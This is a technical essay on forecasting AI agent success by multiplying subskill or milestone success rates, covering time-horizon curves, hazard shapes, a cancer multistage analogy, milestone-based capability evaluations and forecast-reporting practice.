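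| Model | Success at a tenth of the horizon | Success at ten times the horizon | 50% horizon divided by 80% horizon | Doublings from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 93% | 0.1% | 3.1 | 4.45 |
| Hardest subtask | 91% | 9% | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Weibull, κ = 0.6 | 84% | 6% | 6.6 | 7.4 |

Barry found that the Weibull and logistic curves predicted held-out tasks about equally well, and Ord reports that the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Yet the Weibull fit gives a 99% horizon about one-twentieth as long as the logistic fit does. Because the data barely distinguish the two curves, a forecaster cannot use either to predict the date of near-perfect reliability.

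### Different hazards or falling hazards?

If κ were 0.6, multiplying the human time by ten would lower success only as much as multiplying the number of independent subskills by four (10^0.6 ≈ 4.0). The same curve can appear even when the hazard does not fall during any task, so it does not show that AI systems become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a half-life of 10 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The hazard is constant within each task. The last row of the table shows the success rates expected under a single constant hazard that matches the average success rate on one-hour tasks.

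| | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 93% | 87% | 76% | 57% |
| Hard tasks | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0.4% |
| Average | 72% | 56% | 41% | 29% |
| Single constant hazard | 72% | 51% | 26% | 7% |

The average falls slowly because most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao proved that any logistic horizon curve with a slope of 1 or less can result exactly from averaging success curves that each have a constant hazard. The slope is at most 1 whenever the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as Kwa and colleagues found it to be.

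A rising hazard within tasks also fits the horizon curve. In Zhao's model, each task multiplies a common hazard by its own fixed difficulty, and the common hazard follows a Weibull shape. A horizon curve with slope β is then compatible with any within-task shape parameter of β or more. With a slope of 0.86, the hazard within tasks could fall slightly, stay constant or rise steeply, and testing more tasks of the same kind would not show which is true. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 likewise sets only a lower limit on the within-task shape parameter.

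### What repeated runs add

Repeated attempts at the same task can show how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, which the success curve does not show. If all tasks of a certain length were equally hard and a system passed them half the time, two independent attempts at the same task would both succeed 25% of the time. If the system always passed half the tasks and always failed the rest, both attempts would succeed 50% of the time.

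METR's data are closer to the second case. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always passed about a third, never passed another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it passed each of the mixed tasks half the time, two attempts at the same task would both succeed about 42% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of sets of repeated attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent and success depended only on the system and the task's length.

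Zhao showed how to use such results to recover how the hazard changes within a task. Requiring a second attempt at the same task to succeed as well doubles the negative log of the success probability. If the hazard is constant, doubling the task's length does the same, so two attempts at a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. In the example above, both figures are 56%. Matching the effect of the second attempt takes less than a doubling of length if the hazard rises within tasks, and more if it falls.

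The method gave no evidence of a falling hazard when applied to METR's data. Across 20 systems tested on the expanded suite, the median estimate corresponds to a shape of about 1.5, which means the hazard rises. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that gives a similar figure. The length at which four attempts all succeed half the time was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter.

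The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than these figures suggest. Zhao calculated a 95% interval for each system with a horizon of at least 100 minutes. On the expanded suite, nine of ten intervals excluded a constant or falling hazard, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length.

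It also assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as the same work given as a short task, but this assumption failed in Zhao's own paired experiments. Without it, a shape of 1.5 could mean that every step of a long task is harder, rather than that later steps are riskier than earlier ones. Pass-or-fail results at the end of a task usually can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhao recommends using tasks of different length that begin in the same way and recording whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint.

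### How far task length can stand for k

The time a human needs for a task is a rough stand-in for k when a forecaster wants the average delay over a broad set of software tasks. For every system, success falls as tasks get longer, and each doubling of task length has required about one doubling of the horizon. Human time works poorly as a stand-in on tasks that take between 2 and 30 minutes.

Human completion time is also not a literal count of subskills. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues. Because this factor varies, it does not cancel when comparing tasks, as a constant factor would.

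METR also excludes the tasks that best fit the product model. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not count as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. In this kind of work, a failed step does not have to end the attempt, and systems have become better at recovering. Kwa and colleagues classified failed runs and found that GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31, while o1, a later reasoning model, did so in 2 of 32.

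Differences between tasks matter most when forecasting a single task. Averaged over many easy and hard tasks, success takes 7.4 doublings to climb from 10% to 90%, at a slope of 0.86. If the shape within tasks is 1.5 and the same tasks stay relatively hard for each new system, success on any one task climbs that far in 4.45/1.5, or about 3, doublings. At 207 days per doubling, that is 1.7 years instead of 4.2. The steeper rise does not come from that task having more subskills than the others, because plotting tasks one at a time would steepen the curves for short and long tasks equally.

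## Inferring the number of subskills from a measured curve

Researchers usually can't work backwards from a steep success curve, using the product model, to conclude that a task needs many subskills, because a few subskills with steep curves produce almost the same composite curve as many with shallow ones.

The log-log slope of the composite curve equals B × k(1-P^(1/k)), where k is the number of subskills, P is the composite success rate, and B is the steepness of each subskill's logistic curve, 1/(1+(C_mid/C)^B). A hundredfold subskill has a steepness of 0.95. The table lists combinations of B and k that would produce a measured slope of 3.7 at 1% success.

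| Number of subskills | k(1-P^(1/k)) | Steepness of each | Compute increase that takes each from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 3.74 | 3.2-fold |
| 2 | 1.80 | 2.06 | 8.5-fold |
| 10 | 3.69 | 1.00 | 80-fold |
| 100 | 4.50 | 0.82 | 210-fold |
| Unlimited | 4.61 | 0.80 | 240-fold |

Every row matches the measurement, so a researcher who knows only that the subskill takes between an 80-fold and a 240-fold increase cannot tell whether the task requires ten subskills or a million.

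Knowing the subskill's steepness exactly doesn't help much, because the measured curve's slope is also hard to estimate. If the true number of subskills, k, is 10, overestimating the slope by 10% gives a k of 18, and underestimating it by 10% gives about 7. If the estimate is 25% too high, no value of k fits.

Steepness can sometimes rule out an explanation, though. At 1% success, independent logistic subskills cannot give a slope above 4.61 times their own steepness, even if they are learned at different levels of compute. A slope of 8 therefore can't come from any number of subskills that each need a hundredfold increase in compute to climb from 10% to 90%. At least some of the subskills would have to make that climb within a 13-fold increase.

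With power-law-error curves, the composite curve contains no information about k, because k and c appear in its formula only as a product. Ten subskills give the same success rate at every level of compute as a hundred subskills with one-tenth the c, so more data on the composite task cannot distinguish the two cases.

### Two tasks with nearly the same curve

Suppose task A needs 5 logistic subskills. Each reaches 50% success at 10^23 FLOP and climbs from 10% to 90% over a hundredfold increase in compute. Task B needs 100 logistic subskills, which each reach 50% at 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP and make the same climb over a 138-fold increase.

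| Compute | Task A | Task B | One subskill of A | One subskill of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 3.1% | 2.3% | 50% | 96.3% |
| 3.2 × 10^23 | 24% | 25% | 75% | 98.6% |
| 10^24 | 59% | 61% | 90% | 99.5% |
| 3.2 × 10^24 | 83% | 84% | 96.4% | 99.8% |
| 10^25 | 94% | 94% | 98.8% | 99.9% |

The two composite curves are never more than 3 percentage points apart, although B needs twenty times as many subskills. A 100-question test has a standard error of up to 5 points, so it would not reveal the difference.

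Testing a single subskill would distinguish the two tasks. At 10^23 FLOP, one subskill succeeds half the time in task A and 96% of the time in task B, and about twenty attempts should be enough to tell these rates apart. Dividing -ln P for the whole task by -ln F for the subskill then gives k, the number of subskills, which is 3.47/0.693 = 5 for task A and 3.77/0.0377 = 100 for task B. This works for any curve shape, provided that the subskills are equally hard and their success rates multiply.

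The estimate of k, the number of subskills, becomes imprecise when the subskill is nearly perfect. If a researcher measures task B's subskill with 200 attempts, a measurement error of up to one standard error in either direction can put the estimate anywhere from about 70 to 160.

Repeated sampling at lower compute could also separate the tasks. At 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP, task A succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts and task B about once in 27,000. But this comparison works only if the subskills still follow logistic curves at low success rates, and the researcher would have to measure the subskills anyway to check that.

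### Counting the stages of cancer

Cancer researchers tried the same inference in the 1950s. Suppose a cell becomes cancerous after k changes, each of which happens at a small constant rate u. The chance that one particular change has happened by age t is about ut, so the chance that all k have happened is proportional to t^k, as the review *Cancer Evolution* explains. Incidence, the rate at which new cases appear, is therefore proportional to t^(k-1), which is a straight line with slope k-1 on logarithmic axes.

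This inference was more likely to work than its counterpart in AI. Assuming a constant rate fixes the steepness of each step at 1, so only k has to be estimated. The chance that any one cell becomes cancerous also stays tiny, so the slope stays close to its limit rather than flattening as it would if success became common.

In *The age distribution of cancer and a multi-stage theory of carcinogenesis*, Armitage and Doll (1954) examined death rates from 17 types of cancer in England and Wales. For cancers of the oesophagus, stomach, colon, rectum and pancreas, the slopes between ages 25 and 74 ranged from 4.97 to 6.48. These slopes were consistent with a theory that cancer develops after six or seven successive changes.

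Armitage and Doll warned that the slope did not prove the number of stages, because fewer stages would produce the same slope if at least one of the rates rose with age. Deaths from coronary thrombosis and gastric ulcers also rose similarly with age, and they found it hard to believe that all these diseases shared one type of mechanism.

An earlier theory explained the same slope by supposing that a tumour grows only once six or seven cancer cells have formed a colony. The theory also implied that cancer incidence should rise with the fifth or sixth power of the dose of a carcinogen, but experiments generally found that incidence rose in proportion to the dose.

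Three years later, Armitage and Doll (1957) showed in *A Two-stage Theory of Carcinogenesis* that two stages were enough. They supposed that the first change makes a cell's descendants multiply slightly faster than their neighbours, and that a second change in any of those descendants causes cancer. Their fits implied that the number of changed cells grows by about 13% a year, doubling roughly every five years. Exponential growth at that rate has a log-log slope of about 0.13 × 45 = 5.9 at age 45. Their curves had overall slopes of about 5.5 to 6.0 in their steepest parts and matched the death rates about as well as straight lines did.

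The growing group of cells, like a single steep subskill, produces a high slope without adding stages. The fits also could not determine the rates of the two changes separately, only their product with the number of cells at risk, much as a power-law-error curve determines only kc.

Later researchers used measured mutation rates to choose between such models. *Cancer models, genomic instability and somatic cellular Darwinian evolution* (Little, 2010) reviews fits by Moolgavkar and Luebeck to colon cancer data. Models with five or six stages and no growing clones (groups of cells descended from one changed cell) fitted well, as did models with two or three mutations and growing clones. The five- and six-stage models needed mutation rates at least a hundred times higher than the measured ones, while the two-mutation model needed rates at least a hundred times lower. The three-mutation model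 came closer. The comparison depends on what counts as a stage, though. Damage to any one of several genes might produce the same change, and that would make the higher rates more plausible.

More incidence data can favour one model over another without revealing the individual steps. *Parameter estimation for multistage clonal expansion models from cancer incidence data* (Brouwer, Meza and Eisenberg, 2017) fitted models with two, three and four stages to 40 years of US data on pancreatic cancer in men. The three curves largely overlapped, but the four-stage model scored clearly better on a standard statistical criterion. Even so, in the three- and four-stage models, the data determined only the overall rate at which normal cells turned into growing clones, not the rates of the steps in between.

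Differences between people make the count even less certain. In *Single rate-limiting event of carcinogenesis*, Yasui and Liu (2025) divided the population into up to six groups with different propensities for cancer. In their model, each person's risk rises as a power of age and then levels off, at an earlier age for people with a higher propensity. Values of 7, 10 and 13 for k fitted pancreatic cancer in women about equally well. Some of this ambiguity was inevitable because they fitted a flexible model to only 11 age groups, but the incidence curve alone cannot rule out differences between people. The number of subskills is similarly hard to infer from a benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions.

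Biologists can now look for the intermediate stages directly. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* reports DNA sequencing of cheek cells from 1,042 people. The share of cells with cancer-driving mutations rose roughly in proportion to age, mostly because many small clones appeared, while the largest clone in each person grew slowly or levelled off. This contradicts continued exponential growth in that tissue. In blood, however, the largest clones did grow almost exponentially. Two tissues can therefore reach a steep incidence curve by different routes, and researchers had to measure the cells to discover this.

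### Forecasting success that is too rare to observe

Multiplying subskill success rates is more useful for estimating a composite success rate that is too low to measure directly than for inferring the number of subskills. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a milestone method for this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The method divides a task into ordered stages and starts an AI agent at each stage as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The product of the stage success rates estimates how often the agent would complete the whole task.

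The stages don't have to be independent, but the method assumes that every successful attempt passes through all the milestones in the chosen order and that the prepared starting points resemble those the agent would reach by itself.

The method can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose a task has four milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, for an overall success rate of one in 10,000. With 100 attempts per milestone, the standard error of the overall success rate is about 64% of the estimate. It would take about 24,000 complete runs to match that precision.

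Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested the method on ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and made 100 attempts at each milestone. They graded the complete runs twice, once strictly, requiring the right answer at every milestone in the right order, and once on the final answer alone. The table shows five of the tasks.

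| Task | Milestones | Estimate from milestones | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 2 | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |
| Solve puzzles hidden in folders | 5 | 39% | 46% | 79% |
| Calculate volumes of freon | 2 | 56% | 58% | 91% |
| Analyse food sales | 2 | 77% | 73% | 95% |
| Keep doubling a number | 8 | 95% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the success rate fell outside the estimate's 97.5% interval on only one of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval on seven. On two of those seven, it was above by less than 2 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of 100 runs. The gaps on the puzzle, freon and food-sales tasks are much too large to be due to chance.

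The main reason for the underestimates is that agents can reach the right answer without following the chosen milestones, by doing the steps in another order, skipping one, or finding a different solution. Højmark and colleagues had picked highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method. They expect larger underestimates on work such as debugging a big program, where any of several bugs could reasonably be tackled first.

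The starting point used for each milestone can also push the estimate up or down. In the program-modification task, only seven of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and all seven produced poor code that later attempts had to build on. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution instead raised the estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%, which moved it from below the strictly graded success rate of 1% to above it.

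This bias differs from the one in tests with several instructions in one prompt, where multiplying separately measured success rates gave predictions that were too high. Milestone tests partly avoid that problem because they include the earlier work, but they don't count successes reached by another route. A forecaster can't assume the two errors cancel.

Phuong and colleagues used a separate method to estimate success rates for milestones the agent never passed. An expert picks each action from a list of the agent's possible next actions, and the estimated success rate is lowered according to how far down the list the expert had to go. Even picking the first action halves the estimate, so ten trivial steps reduce it about a thousandfold. On the number-doubling task, which the agent completed 96% of the time, the method's estimate was 0.4%. The estimate is wrong because the method treats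 every action as a hard subskill, even easy ones.

### When every milestone attempt fails

If an agent never passes any milestone, the risk also depends on what happens after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride et al., 2026) extends the milestone method to agents that make many attempts, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. If an agent passes each of k milestones with a small probability p and must start again after every failure, its chance of finishing within B attempts is approximately B × p^k. If it keeps each milestone it has passed, the chance is approximately (Bp)^k/k!, which grows much faster with B.

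They applied this to a task called "Implement paper" from the study by Phuong and colleagues. Two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models had each failed all ten unguided attempts at each of the task's four milestones. At 97.5% confidence, each model's forty failures are compatible with a success rate as high as 8.8% on every milestone. An agent with that rate would complete all four in a row about once in 16,600 tries. To finish the task, it would need an average of about 18,000 milestone attempts if each failure sent it back to the beginning, or about 45 if it could save its progress.

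Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent could make, given the same forty failures, with the chance of completion still at or below 1%. They found 185 attempts if failures erase all progress and 10 if the agent keeps its progress. A large k therefore offers much less protection against an agent that can keep its progress.

Both limits assume that the agent cannot skip milestones or find another route, and that it does no better from the states it reaches in use than from the prepared ones. The test data cannot confirm these assumptions, and the results of Højmark and colleagues give reason to doubt them for many tasks.

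Other recent work replaces hand-chosen milestones with thresholds on a score. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes adaptive multilevel splitting, which estimates how often a score exceeds a low threshold, then how often a score above that threshold also exceeds a higher one, and so on up to the rare event. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related method, subset simulation, to estimate how often a model's responses reach a given severity.

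Every response above the highest threshold is also above the lower ones, so no success can bypass a level. This removes the problem of alternative routes, but it requires a score that measures progress towards the event. Few people know how to write such a score for an open-ended project. The number of levels is also chosen as part of the method and is unrelated to the number of subskills the task needs.

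### Reporting a forecast

Milestone rates describe an existing system. To forecast a larger one, a researcher has to extend each rate along an assumed curve and then multiply the extended rates. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 30% of the time, and so completes the whole task 0.8% of the time. The table shows the predictions for two curve shapes and two subskill widths as compute increases.

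| Curve for each milestone | Success at 10 times the compute | Success at 100 times | Compute increase needed for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, hundredfold | 40% | 89% | 14 times |
| Power-law-error, hundredfold | 36% | 80% | 18 times |
| Logistic, thousandfold | 18% | 63% | 52 times |
| Power-law-error, thousandfold | 18% | 54% | 77 times |

The width matters more than the shape here. If compute grows fivefold a year, the agent reaches 50% success in anywhere from 1.6 to 2.7 years, before any allowance for error in the 30% figures or for routes that bypass the milestones. Someone who publishes such a forecast should report:

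1. **Subskill data.** Give the success rate, number of attempts and systems tested for each subskill. Say whether the system faced it alone or as part of the longer task, and where its starting point came from.
2. **Assumed shape.** Name the curve, its width and any ceiling. Say how close to 100% the measurements go.
3. **k and its unit.** State what one subskill is, who fixed the count, and whether they did so before seeing the composite curve. Use the success curve for that same unit.
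4. **Test of the product.** Compare the product with complete runs on a shorter version of the task, or with a stronger system that succeeds often enough to measure. Grade those runs by their final result, and say whether the agent can retry or save its progress.
5. **Range of results.** Repeat the calculation with at least two plausible shapes and two widths, and include the sampling error. Report the range of compute or dates at which success would reach 10% and 50%, instead of a single curve.
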